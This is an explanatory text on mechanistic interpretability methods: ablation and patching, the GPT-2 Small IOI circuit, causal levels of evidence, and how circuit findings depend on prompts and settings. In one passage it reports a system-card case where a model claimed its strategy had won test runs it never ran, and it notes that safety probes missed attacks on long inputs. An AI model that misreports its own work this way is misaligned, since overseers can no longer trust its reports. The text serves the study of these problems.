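# Stating the conditions under which interpretability claims hold

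## Interpretability claims and the conditions they depend on

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network turns its input into its output, explained in steps that a person can follow. Researchers change the numbers inside a trained model, observe the effect on its answer, and report that a certain part of the network does a certain job. Many such reports have failed to carry over when somebody changed the prompts, the method of switching a part off, or the score. This can happen even when the original measurements were correct, because a result holds under particular conditions, and readers who do not know those conditions will assume others.

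### Components and activations

The models discussed here are transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. A higher logit means a higher probability. At each position in the text, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which begins as a representation of the token and its place in the sequence. *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) explains that every later part of the network reads from this stream and writes back to it.

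A model's components include attention heads, which move information between positions. At the end of a sentence, for example, a head gives each earlier token a weight and copies forward information about the tokens with the largest weights. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers are also components, and they work on one position at a time. According to Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), each neuron in an MLP layer adds one fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how strongly the neuron fires. A connection between two components also counts as a component, since researchers can intervene on it alone.

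A component's activations are the numbers it produces while the model processes one input. They change with every prompt, whereas the model's weights stay fixed after training.

### Ablation, patching and steering

Inspecting activations can show that a head's output varies with, say, a person's name, but not that the model uses that output. To test whether it does, researchers intervene. For years they have used the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" as a test case, where the correct next word is "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification (IOI).

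Ablation overwrites a component's activation to remove its contribution. On the IOI prompt, one might overwrite the output of a single head and check whether "Mary" still outscores "John". The replacement value can be zero, a mean over some set of prompts, or the activation from another prompt (resampling). This choice determines what the ablation removes. A mean over sentences that all have a name in the same position erases which name it was but keeps the information that a name was there, while zero erases both.

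Patching copies an activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another. Suppose the clean prompt is the IOI sentence, and the corrupted prompt is the same sentence with Mary as the giver, so the right answer is "John". If copying a head's output from the corrupted run into the clean run changes the model's answer to "John", that output carried information that determines the answer. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) treats patching as a type of ablation, though it notes that "ablation" usually implies deleting something and "patching" only changing it.

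Steering adds a direction, called the steering vector, to a model's activations to push its output towards some behaviour. For the IOI prompt, an experimenter could take the average difference between activations on prompts with the answer "John" and prompts with the answer "Mary", and add it to push the model towards "John". The effect depends on how much of the vector the experimenter adds. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model on four different tasks at four different strengths.

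### The IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that its discoverers say carries out some behaviour. The most studied one in a language model comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which examined GPT-2 Small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. The paper built its indirect object identification (IOI) prompts from 15 sentence templates, filled with random names, places and objects. Its main metric was the logit difference, which is the logit for the right name minus the logit for the wrong one. This difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 prompts, and the right name outscored the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

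"Interpretability in the Wild" traced its circuit backwards from the output. One head at a time, it replaced the head's activations with those from a prompt with three unrelated names, only along the direct route to the output, and noted which heads made the logit difference drop. It then looked for the heads that fed those heads, and repeated this step towards the input. The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven groups.

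| Group | Heads | Role on the IOI prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token Heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate Token Heads | 3 | At the second "John", signal that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction Heads | 4 | Produce the same signal by way of the Previous Token Heads |
| S-Inhibition Heads | 4 | At the last token, reduce the Name Mover Heads' attention to "John" (S stands for subject) |
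| Name Mover Heads | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative Name Mover Heads | 2 | Push the output away from the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover Heads | 8 | Copy the name when the Name Mover Heads are ablated |

Together, the heads implement a short algorithm that finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the other. In one experiment supporting this account, Wang and colleagues patched in the outputs of the four S-Inhibition Heads from prompts with the two people's roles exchanged. The logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, meaning the wrong name now led by almost as much as the right one had before.

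Ablating all three Name Mover Heads at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because the backup heads compensated. Someone who ran only this experiment could have concluded that the Name Mover Heads hardly matter.

The headline score measures faithfulness, that is, how closely the circuit reproduces the full model's output when everything outside it is ablated. Write F(M) for the average logit difference of the full model and F(C) for the average when only the circuit's heads keep their own activations. Wang and colleagues found

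|F(M) − F(C)| = 0.46, with F(M) = 3.56.

The gap is 13% of the full model's logit difference, so the circuit recovers 87%.

They also showed that such a score does not by itself show that a circuit is complete. A simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backup and negative heads, left a gap of only 0.1. But it was easier to prove incomplete, because ablating the same heads in the simpler circuit and in the full model often left the model performing much better. The 26-head circuit passed most of these tests but failed the hardest, a targeted search that found sets of heads whose removal left the circuit and the model as much as 3.09 apart, most of the original 3.56.

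### What one sentence leaves out

Someone summarising this work might write, "These heads perform IOI in GPT-2." That sentence is true under certain validity conditions, which are facts about the model, inputs, intervention or metric on which the truth of a finding depends. A validity statement is a written list of a claim's validity conditions, including what nobody has tested.

The circuit is from GPT-2 Small, the smallest model in the GPT-2 family. Wang and colleagues also took a preliminary look at GPT-2 Medium and again found a small set of heads that act directly on the output, but not all of them attended to the two names.

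"IOI" refers to the 15 templates, in which the giver's name appears twice before the blank and the recipient's appears once. When the researchers inserted a sentence that repeated the recipient's name, the full model ranked the wrong name above the right one in 23% of cases, compared with 0.7% on the ordinary prompts. They did not work out what the circuit does on these altered prompts.

The meaning of "perform" depends on a metric (logit difference), an average over prompts, and a replacement value (the mean over three-name prompts built from the same template). Miller and colleagues later found that the IOI score changes considerably when these choices change.

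"These heads" also relied on the model's MLP layers. Wang and colleagues left every MLP layer intact, and when they ablated all the MLP layers after the first, the model could no longer do the task. They also kept each head switched on only at certain token positions, which is why the paper can describe the circuit as 1.1% of all pairs of head and position, although its 26 heads are 18% of the model's 144. The phrase also suggests that no other heads are involved, which the search for mismatches calls into doubt.

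This six-word claim depends on eight conditions: model size, prompts, metric, averaging, replacement value, untouched components, token positions, and completeness. Most of them appear in the original paper, but other people drop them when they shorten the claim. The missing conditions start to cause problems when those people use the short version.

### Three ways to reuse a finding

Later research often takes a published finding as a premise. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a study of the prompts on which GPT-2 Small gets IOI wrong, starts from the known circuit and reports an accuracy of roughly 80%. Wang and colleagues found that the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Both figures may be correct, because the right name received an average probability of only 49% and a third word could still have ranked first. If the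 lower figure counts those cases as errors (a difference in prompts could also explain the gap), then in many of the "failures" the right name still beat the wrong one, and a fault in the name-moving heads would not be the cause.

Worse, another study may contradict the premise. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave conflicting explanations of the same mechanism. A third study found that both were partly correct but not comparable, because their methods differed. A team that had built on either of the first two studies would have unknowingly inherited the limits of that study's method.

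Researchers also use published circuits to test automated methods for finding circuits. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that tries removing each connection in a model and keeps those whose removal changes the output by more than a set threshold. They tested it by comparing its circuits, and those of two rival methods, with circuits that people had already worked out, including IOI. The results depended heavily on the choice of corrupted prompts. On two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, ACDC did poorly when it patched in activations from other prompts and perfectly when it patched in zeros.

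Miller and colleagues traced one of these failures to the answer key, which depended on a replacement value that had not been stated. The tiny model reports what share of the characters so far are x's, and it uses one of its connections only for each token's position. Because positions are the same in every prompt, resampling preserves this information and the connection looks useless. Zero ablation removes the information, which makes the connection look essential. The answer key included the connection, but the three algorithms all used or approximated resampling. When Miller and colleagues wrote a key that fitted resampling and had all three algorithms ablate connections, each recovered the circuit perfectly.

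Labels for individual heads can mislead in the same way. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) graded AI research agents by how well their explanations matched those in published circuit studies. One head in the IOI circuit of another model, Pythia-160M, had the published label "previous-token head", but on 150 passages of general text it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. Unless the label states the inputs on which it holds, a grader would penalise an agent for reporting what it saw. The agents' underlying model, Claude Opus 4.1, could also recite the heads of the IOI circuit from memory, so an agent could match the published circuit without running an experiment. Researchers still use the IOI circuit for validation. Of the thirteen discovery algorithms in the toolkit that Seth and colleagues released in 2026, seven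 have been validated only on GPT-2 and IOI.

The stakes are higher when a finding supports a safety judgement or tool, and this use is growing. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team now works mainly on present-day AI safety problems, including investigating why a model misbehaved.

In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic looked for things the model represented internally but left unsaid. It used a natural language autoencoder, a tool that describes an activation in words, introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026). In one session the model wrote that its new game strategy had won its test runs, although it had run nothing, and the readout at those words described an invented experiment.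 Anthropic concluded that none of the patterns it found pointed to significant misalignment, and noted in parentheses that all the activations came from an early snapshot of the model. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic states that its evaluations use the final snapshots unless it specifies otherwise, so without the note readers would have assumed that this evidence was about the released model.

Claims about interpretability tools are most likely to leave out which inputs they hold for. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, for instance to detect that a user wants help with a cyberattack. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that existing probe designs performed poorly when inputs went from short to long. An operator who knew only the scores on short inputs would have trusted a monitor that misses attacks in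 long ones. The team needed new designs and more varied training data to make probes generalise broadly, and its findings informed the probes Google has since deployed.

Some changes in conditions do little or no harm. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), probes trained on conversations with simulated software tools did almost as well on conversations where the tools really ran. The detection score fell by 0.012, with a margin of error that includes zero. The researchers also varied which model had produced the conversations and whether requests were direct or adversarial. Five of the six shifts moved the score by no more than 0.012. The exception was training on conversations from one model, DeepSeek V4.1, and testing on those from another. It would have been hard to predict that only this shift would matter, so a team that wants to rely on such a probe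 needs to know which shifts its developers tested and has to test the rest itself.

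## Stating exactly what was measured and choosing words that match it

A team can list the conditions under which a claim holds only once it knows which quantity the experimenters were trying to measure. "The Name Mover Heads matter for IOI" does not specify a quantity. It could mean that the heads' outputs vary with the right answer, that ablating the heads lowers the logit difference, or that copying their clean outputs into a corrupted run restores performance. The same heads can score high on one of these measures and close to zero on another.

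### From a loose claim to a target quantity

The exact number that researchers want to estimate is the target quantity, which statisticians call the estimand. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes it in a form that fits most ablation and patching experiments:

θ = E[Y(X, I)], with X drawn from D and I drawn from Π

Here X is an input, I is an intervention, and Y(X, I) is the score on that input under that intervention. D is the distribution of inputs that the claim covers, Π is the distribution of interventions, and E is the mean over both. An experiment samples only some inputs and interventions, so it estimates θ, and much of Asiaee's paper is about putting confidence intervals around that estimate.

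Take the ablation claim first: "The Name Mover Heads are important for IOI." To turn it into a target quantity, let X be a prompt from Wang and colleagues' 15 templates. Let I overwrite the outputs of the three Name Mover Heads with their mean over three-name prompts from the same template. There is only one intervention, so Π puts all its weight on it. Writing g for the logit difference,

θ = E[g(X) − g_ablated(X)].

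With the 5% fall that Wang and colleagues measured (θ ≈ 0.2), the claim becomes: "In GPT-2 Small, on prompts from these templates, replacing the outputs of the three Name Mover Heads with template means lowers the logit difference by about 5% on average." This claim is longer and much less impressive than the original, but another team could check it.

A patching claim might be "The Name Mover Heads carry the answer." Now X is a pair of prompts, one clean and one corrupted, and I copies the heads' activations from the clean run into the corrupted one. Asiaee scores the share of the lost behaviour that comes back:

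Y = (g_patched − g_corrupted) / (g_clean − g_corrupted), clipped to lie between 0 and 1.

Suppose the logit difference is 3 on the clean prompt, −3 on the corrupted prompt and 1.5 after patching. The patch has recovered 4.5 of the 6 points, so Y = 0.75. Negative values are clipped to 0, so a patch that makes the answer worse gets the same score as one that does nothing. In Asiaee's experiments on GPT-2 Small, average recovery was 0.964 for a circuit of three name-mover heads and 0.972 for a circuit of 13 heads.

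People often leave out Π, yet changing it alone can change the result. Asiaee took a small network that classifies handwritten digits and kept only the 256 of 512 units in one layer whose activations varied most. Asiaee then swapped some of those units' values, in both the reduced network and the original, for values from another image and checked whether the two networks still gave the same prediction. When each unit had a 10% chance of a swap, the networks agreed 99% of the time. At a 50% chance, they agreed 69% of the time. A reader told only that "the reduced network is faithful to the original" can't tell which test was run.

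### Association, intervention and counterfactual

A precise number can still be the wrong kind of evidence for a claim. The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies these levels to interpretability. Its running example is refusal, where a language model declines a request. Here, h stands for the activations at some layer and y for whether the model refuses.

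At the level of association, a researcher tests whether h predicts refusal in ordinary runs, that is, whether p(y | h) differs from p(y). One way is to train a probe on h to distinguish prompts the model refuses from prompts it answers. If the probe succeeds, the researcher can say that refusal is decodable from this layer, but not that the layer computes refusal, because earlier layers might encode some other concept that affects both h and the refusal.

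At the level of intervention, the researcher overwrites h with a chosen value h′ and compares p(y | do(h := h′)) with p(y). The "do" means that the researcher set the value rather than observing it. A difference supports the claim that intervening on h changes refusal under the tested conditions. It does not show that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the intervention will work on new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals).

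A counterfactual question concerns a single event. For example, if a particular prompt jailbroke the model, what change to the activations would have made the model refuse? The answer supports a claim about that run, but extending it to other prompts requires further assumptions.

Joshi and colleagues hold that evidence from one level does not support a claim at a higher one. They also consider counterfactual evidence exceptionally hard to obtain. Pearl's method has three steps: infer the hidden circumstances behind the observed event, make the change, and work out the result with those circumstances held fixed. They argue that patching performs only the second step.

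This seems too pessimistic for some questions. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, points out that counterfactuals are hard to obtain in clinical trials but easy in neural networks, because researchers can see and control the whole computation. Asiaee treats the network as deterministic once the input and the intervention are fixed. If so, there are no hidden circumstances to infer, and anyone can rerun the jailbroken prompt with one activation overwritten to see what happens. The difficulty returns when the question is about a concept, such as whether the model would have refused had it recognised the request as harmful. Answering that requires knowing which change in activations amounts to recognising harm and nothing else.

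The word "counterfactual" in a paper does little to show which level the paper's evidence reaches. Mueller, for example, uses it for any activation that a component would not naturally have on the given input, including those set by ordinary ablations.

### Equivalence classes and identification assumptions

Even evidence from the right level may fit several explanations. An equivalence class is a set of hypotheses that can't be told apart using the available ways of interacting with the model. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, only one of them magnetised, that can't be distinguished by looking at them or weighing them but can be with a magnet. A quantity is identifiable up to an equivalence class if it has one value for all the hypotheses in the class and other values outside it. Measuring it then shows which class the correct hypothesis belongs to, but not which hypothesis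 in that class is correct.

These classes can be very large. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to search exhaustively, and they found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations as a series of logic gates, which makes more than 45,000 explanations, most of them incompatible. Preferring the simplest circuit did not reduce these to a single explanation.

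A toy network is weak evidence about language models, but something similar happens in them. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, studied a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C, and should continue with D. They ran the ACDC algorithm on five Pythia models, using common tokens in some runs and rare ones in others, and obtained 75 circuits. Although the circuits had different connections, the models did not seem to handle rare tokens by a different mechanism. Connections found only with one group of tokens also helped with the others, and in every model except the smallest, a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers concluded that ACDC picks from a class of interchangeable circuits.

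In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tried 15,840 combinations of settings for finding the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small, using only options that appear in published implementations. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit, and the median pair of circuits had 4% of their connections in common. Mahale then turned each circuit into a short standardised statement of the kind a company might file with a regulator, giving the part of the network responsible and the circuit's size. Two randomly chosen statements differed 73% of the time. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the second most common to late layers. The functional agreement between these circuits was also barely above chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

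The disagreement may have arisen because Bayat Makou and colleagues changed only the input tokens and repeated the extraction, while Mahale also changed the metric, the ablation and the discovery objective. Those additional changes alter the target quantity, and circuits found for different target quantities need not do the same thing. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the models and tasks also differed. Still, a single run of a discovery algorithm would not have justified the phrase "the circuit" in either case.

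To get from a measured effect to a named cause, researchers need identification assumptions: things that must be true for the effect to show that the mechanism is responsible. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, propose that papers list them, and name three for patching:

- **Circuit completeness:** the chosen components account for all the causal pathways.
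- **Pathway exclusivity:** the patch does not activate parallel circuits that are normally dormant.
- **Metric sufficiency:** the score reflects the causal property of interest.

Measuring a large patching effect doesn't test whether the proposed mechanism is complete or exclusive, because the effect could have travelled through a parallel or dormant pathway. Sometimes other evidence bears on these assumptions. For example, the IOI circuit failed its hardest completeness test, so calling it the whole mechanism means assuming something the original paper gives reason to doubt.

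### Why a patching effect does not show necessity

Researchers can patch in two directions. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call it denoising to copy a clean activation into a corrupted run, which tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies a corrupted activation into a clean run and tests whether the clean activation was necessary to maintain the behaviour. The two can give opposite answers. Suppose components A and B both feed into C, which produces the output:

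| How C works | Denoise A alone | Noise A alone |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | No effect, because B is still corrupted | The behaviour breaks |
| C needs either A or B | The behaviour returns | No effect, because B is still clean |

In the bottom row, a researcher who only denoises will see the behaviour return and may report A as the mechanism. But the behaviour doesn't require A, because B can also produce it.

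The Name Mover Heads resemble the case in the bottom row. Asiaee recovered 96% of the IOI behaviour by restoring three name-mover heads, while Wang and colleagues lost only 5% by ablating all three. The two percentages are not directly comparable because the scores and replacement activations differed, but the gap is still large enough to matter. Someone who saw only the 96% would expect the model to fail without these heads.

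Restoring the behaviour also does not mean that a component can do the task alone. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron combines the two words and raises the score for "Prize". Denoising only the neuron restores the answer even though the head is essential, because the neuron's clean activation already includes the head's contribution. This effect is strongest for components near the output, such as the Name Mover Heads.

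Noising comes closer to testing necessity, and Joshi and colleagues recommend doing both. But a corrupted activation may contain misleading information, and a model that fails with it might have succeeded if the original information had only been removed. For example, the role-swapping patch on the S-Inhibition Heads showed that their outputs can reverse the model's answer, but not what the model would do without them. An average can also hide prompts on which the component made no difference. For a single prompt x₀, "S was necessary" is the counterfactual claim that the output on x₀ would have changed if S had been ablated.

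The opposite mistake is to conclude that a component does nothing because ablating it has no effect. Mueller illustrates this with two children who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken it, so a test that removes one rock at a time would suggest that neither did. Philosophers call this overdetermination. In a related case, preemption, one rock arrives first and the other would have hit the bottle only if the first had missed. The backup heads in the IOI circuit work like the later rock.

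To find such cases, researchers must ablate components in combination. GPT-2 Small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and more than 10⁴³ subsets, so testing every subset is impossible. Mueller suggests searching greedily through sets of components and injecting high activations into inactive components. The problem may be milder in practice. Backup components usually compensate only in part. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backups made up about 70% of the lost effect, leaving about 30% for a researcher to notice. In 2024, Mueller also knew of no confirmed case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, because the contributions of several components usually add up and each remains measurable.

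To show that a component is the only route, a researcher would have to state which alternatives count, such as all circuits of up to 30 heads, and then search among them to rule them out. Méloux and colleagues could do this for XOR only because their network was so small.

### How often the wording goes beyond the evidence

Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study to see how common such overstatements are. They took 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and rated each claim's method and wording separately on Pearl's scale. Among methods, for example, probing counted as association and ablation as intervention. In the wording, "mediates" counted as intervention, while "encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" counted as counterfactual. They recorded a gap when a claim's wording ranked above its method.

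Of the 185 scorable claims, 99 had a gap (53.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 63%). Of these, 76 were one level too high, typically because a paper described a patching result as "the circuit" or said that a component "performs" a task. The other 23 were two levels too high, as when researchers train a probe and write that the model "encodes" something. Abstracts were no worse than the rest of the papers, so lack of space does not explain the pattern.

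These figures need caution because language models did the annotation. Claude Opus 4.5 extracted and classified the claims under human oversight. In a check that people set up, 43 of the claims were compared with the original papers, and 84% needed no correction. Seven models, including Opus 4.5 with a fixed prompt, then classified all 186 claims again. Their agreement on the level of the method was 0.66 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Their agreement on the level of the wording was 0.56, below the threshold of 0.6 set in advance. The share of claims classified as having a gap ranged from 34% for DeepSeek V3 to 66% for Mistral Large, and the share for Opus 4.5 fell from 53.5% on the first pass to 42% on the second. The paper reports no figure for agreement between the models and human annotators.

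The result also depends on how a few common words are interpreted. Authors may write "the circuit" to mean only the one they found. When Joshi and colleagues reclassified 12 claims whose gap rested only on such conventions, the share fell to 47%. "Encodes" is a bigger problem because the instructions to the annotators classify it as counterfactual, while the checklist at the end of the same appendix gives "X encodes Y" as an example of association. Under the checklist, a probing paper that uses the word has no gap.

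The study is therefore good evidence that many papers use wording that readers could take too strongly, but weak evidence for any exact percentage. The researchers did not choose the papers at random, so the confidence interval does not describe the whole field. They also warn against citing the gap rate as a sign that the findings are unreliable. Some papers already match their wording to their evidence. The researchers name two as models, including Kramár and colleagues' work on probes for Gemini, which reports how well the probes perform and makes no claims about mechanisms.

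### Choosing the verb

In Joshi and colleagues' checklist, authors write down the target quantity, the level of the method and the level the claim requires. If the claim requires a higher level than the method provides, they should run a stronger experiment or choose a weaker verb. They then list which alternatives remain open, what they varied to test robustness, and where the claim stops applying. For the Name Mover ablation, the level is intervention, the backup heads are an open alternative, and the claim applies only to GPT-2 Small and the 15 templates. This evidence supports the wording "changes" but not "is necessary for".

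The requirements for the first two verbs in the table come directly from the checklist. Those for the last two also take into account the problems with patching and uniqueness described above.

| Verb | Level | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| "predicts" | Association | A probe or correlation that holds on inputs the researchers did not use to fit it |
| "changes" | Intervention | An ablation, patching or steering effect, with the inputs, the intervention and the score stated |
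| "is necessary for" | Counterfactual | Ablation or noising that breaks the behaviour on the individual inputs the claim covers, and with more than one replacement value |
| "implements" | Counterfactual | Interventions on each proposed step that change the output as the algorithm predicts, tests of both sufficiency and necessity, and a search for rival explanations within a stated class |

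## Stating which inputs the claim covers

In the formula for a target quantity, D is the distribution of inputs. Papers often describe D only by a task name, such as "IOI prompts", which also covers sentences nobody tested. A usable description would let another team generate more prompts of the same kind and decide whether the claim covers a new prompt.

For prompts built like the IOI sentences, the description starts with the templates (the fixed wording) and the fillers (the names, places and objects that fill the gaps). It also includes the order in which the names appear, and any filter, such as keeping only prompts that the model answers correctly. It gives the number of prompts used to find the circuit and the number used to test it. Finally, it lists held-out variants (kinds of prompt not used to find the circuit) and the result on each.

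### Repeating the recipient's name

Wang and colleagues' algorithm discards the repeated name, which implies how the model should behave when both names are repeated. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested two such prompt variants on GPT-2 Small in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. DoubleIO prompts insert a sentence such as "Mary was happy" before John gives Mary the drink. Both names then occur twice, so the algorithm has no name left to output. TripleIO prompts also insert "Mary sat on a bench". If the model discards the most repeated name, it should give the wrong answer, "John".

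Neither prediction held. The researchers generated 200 prompts of each kind and measured the average logit difference:

| Prompts | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The model still favoured the right name on average, but less strongly. The original circuit kept most of its score on DoubleIO and all of it on TripleIO, where it scored 2.6 times as high as the model it was meant to explain.

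This happened because faithfulness tests ablate everything outside the circuit, and the IOI circuit keeps its repetition-detecting heads active only at the second "John". On a DoubleIO prompt, the full model also detects the repeated "Mary", and one S-Inhibition Head, 8.6 (layer 8, head 6), attends about equally to both names. The ablation removes the signal from the second "Mary", so the circuit detects only the repeated "John" and reliably suppresses that name, the wrong answer. Nainani and colleagues call this "S2 Hacking", after the label for the second occurrence of the subject.

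They then searched for new circuits on the two variants, using Wang and colleagues' original method, and found all 26 heads again. The DoubleIO circuit added 10 connections to the original 110, and the TripleIO circuit added 20, all starting from the extra occurrences of the recipient's name. These larger circuits recovered 77% and 79% of the model's logit difference.

The paper concludes that the circuit generalises surprisingly well, which is fair for the list of heads but not for the connections or the algorithm. The algorithm, "discard the repeated name", can't explain how the model chooses between two repeated names. Their order seems to be part of the explanation, because the model did better when the recipient came first, and one Previous Token Head responded mainly to whichever name appeared first.

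### Name order and wording

The order of the names matters on ordinary IOI prompts too. The usual example names John before Mary and follows the pattern BABA, where B is the giver, A is the recipient, and the last A is the answer. If the opening clause names Mary first, the pattern is ABBA. Most studies mix the two patterns and report an average.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each prompt. They started with the components that directly affect the answer. For each attention head, they looked for a small set of signals from earlier components that the head needs to keep attending to the same word, then repeated this step towards the input. They used 15 wordings in both name orders and grouped the prompts by how much their circuits had in common.

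In GPT-2 Small, the circuits split cleanly into an ABBA group and a BABA group, and wording made no clear difference within either. Both groups use Name Mover Head 9.9, but the head's inputs differ greatly between them. In the BABA example, four earlier heads mark the recipient's name with a signal that the method labels "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 writes the same signal at the final word, "to", and head 9.9 attends to the name because the two signals match. In ABBA prompts, the recipient's name comes first, so it can't be the second item, and head 9.9 relies instead on more general signals about parallel or repeated structure.

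The split is better supported than this explanation of it. A language model wrote the labels, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 Small had a label that fitted their strongest examples significantly better than it fitted random text. Franco and colleagues call the interpretations suggestive. The split also doesn't hold for every model. In Pythia-160M, the circuits grouped by wording instead of name order. A description that records only the name order might therefore be enough for one model and too vague for another.

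Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found a similar dependence on templates in other tasks. In one, subject-verb agreement, the model has to continue "The book on the table" with a singular verb. In GPT-2 Small, the templates for this task fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no connections. They argue that because the number of possible templates is unlimited, it may be impossible to find one circuit that covers a whole task.

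A circuit found on one template may also work on other inputs. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes an agreement circuit that carried over to other templates, naturalistic sentences and new words. Of the small changes tested on one template, only adding an adverb before the verb caused a problem. Researchers should measure how far each circuit extends.

In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) varied the syntax, complexity or subject matter of four tasks. In three models, they found a circuit on each variant and tested it on the other variants of the same task. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. For IOI in GPT-2 Small, circuits transferred in both directions for none of the seven pairs. Any drop larger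 than the sampling noise counted as a failure, so some of these failures may be small, but others were large. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

Pooling different kinds of prompts can hide differences in how a model handles them. When Rai and colleagues mixed equal numbers of addition prompts and prompts about which object is in which box, they found a single circuit with a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. But the circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the one found on boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. Nearly all the connections in the mixed circuit also appeared in one or both of the separate circuits. A high score on a varied dataset is therefore weak evidence for a single mechanism, and researchers should report results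 separately for each template and name order.

Knowing which inputs a model uses a circuit for can also help predict what the model will do. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) located circuits on sums written in digits and checked whether models also used them on sums in verbal formats. Models that did not use the circuit almost always failed, while those that did sometimes succeeded.

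### Resampled and paraphrased data

Even with fixed templates, the circuit depends on which prompts are in the sample. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this dependence on three tasks and three models using EAP-IG, a discovery method that uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection. In one test, they made 100 bootstrap datasets by randomly resampling the original prompts with replacement. In others, they generated new datasets or paraphrased the prompts. They compared circuits by Jaccard overlap, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either.

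| Change to the data | Average over models and tasks | IOI, GPT-2 Small | IOI, Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| New datasets | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Paraphrases | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

Resampling the same prompts (the bootstrap) changed the circuits more than rewriting the prompts did, which is odd. Méloux and colleagues compare the bootstrap to having too little data, and found that the effect of a connection varies a lot between prompts even when measured exactly. But for Llama-3.2-1B on IOI, the bootstrap circuits gave a different answer from the model on 66% of prompts, against 15% for circuits from new datasets. Resampling alone seems unlikely to cause such a gap, so something else may have differed between the runs.

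The paper tentatively suggests calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap datasets. The IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small would fail this test. A better discovery method might help, since Wu and colleagues developed one whose circuits overlapped at least as much as those from EAP-IG when they redrew the sample.

The high overlap for paraphrases may be consistent with the near-zero overlap between some of Wu and colleagues' templates, because Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single prompts, while Méloux and colleagues compared circuits averaged over whole datasets. An average over several mechanisms can be stable as long as their proportions stay about the same.

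In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) asked how well a task's circuit describes individual prompts and whether it belongs to that task. They studied six tasks, including IOI, in five models. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the 10% of components with the highest scores. The task's circuit consisted of the components selected for at least half the prompts.

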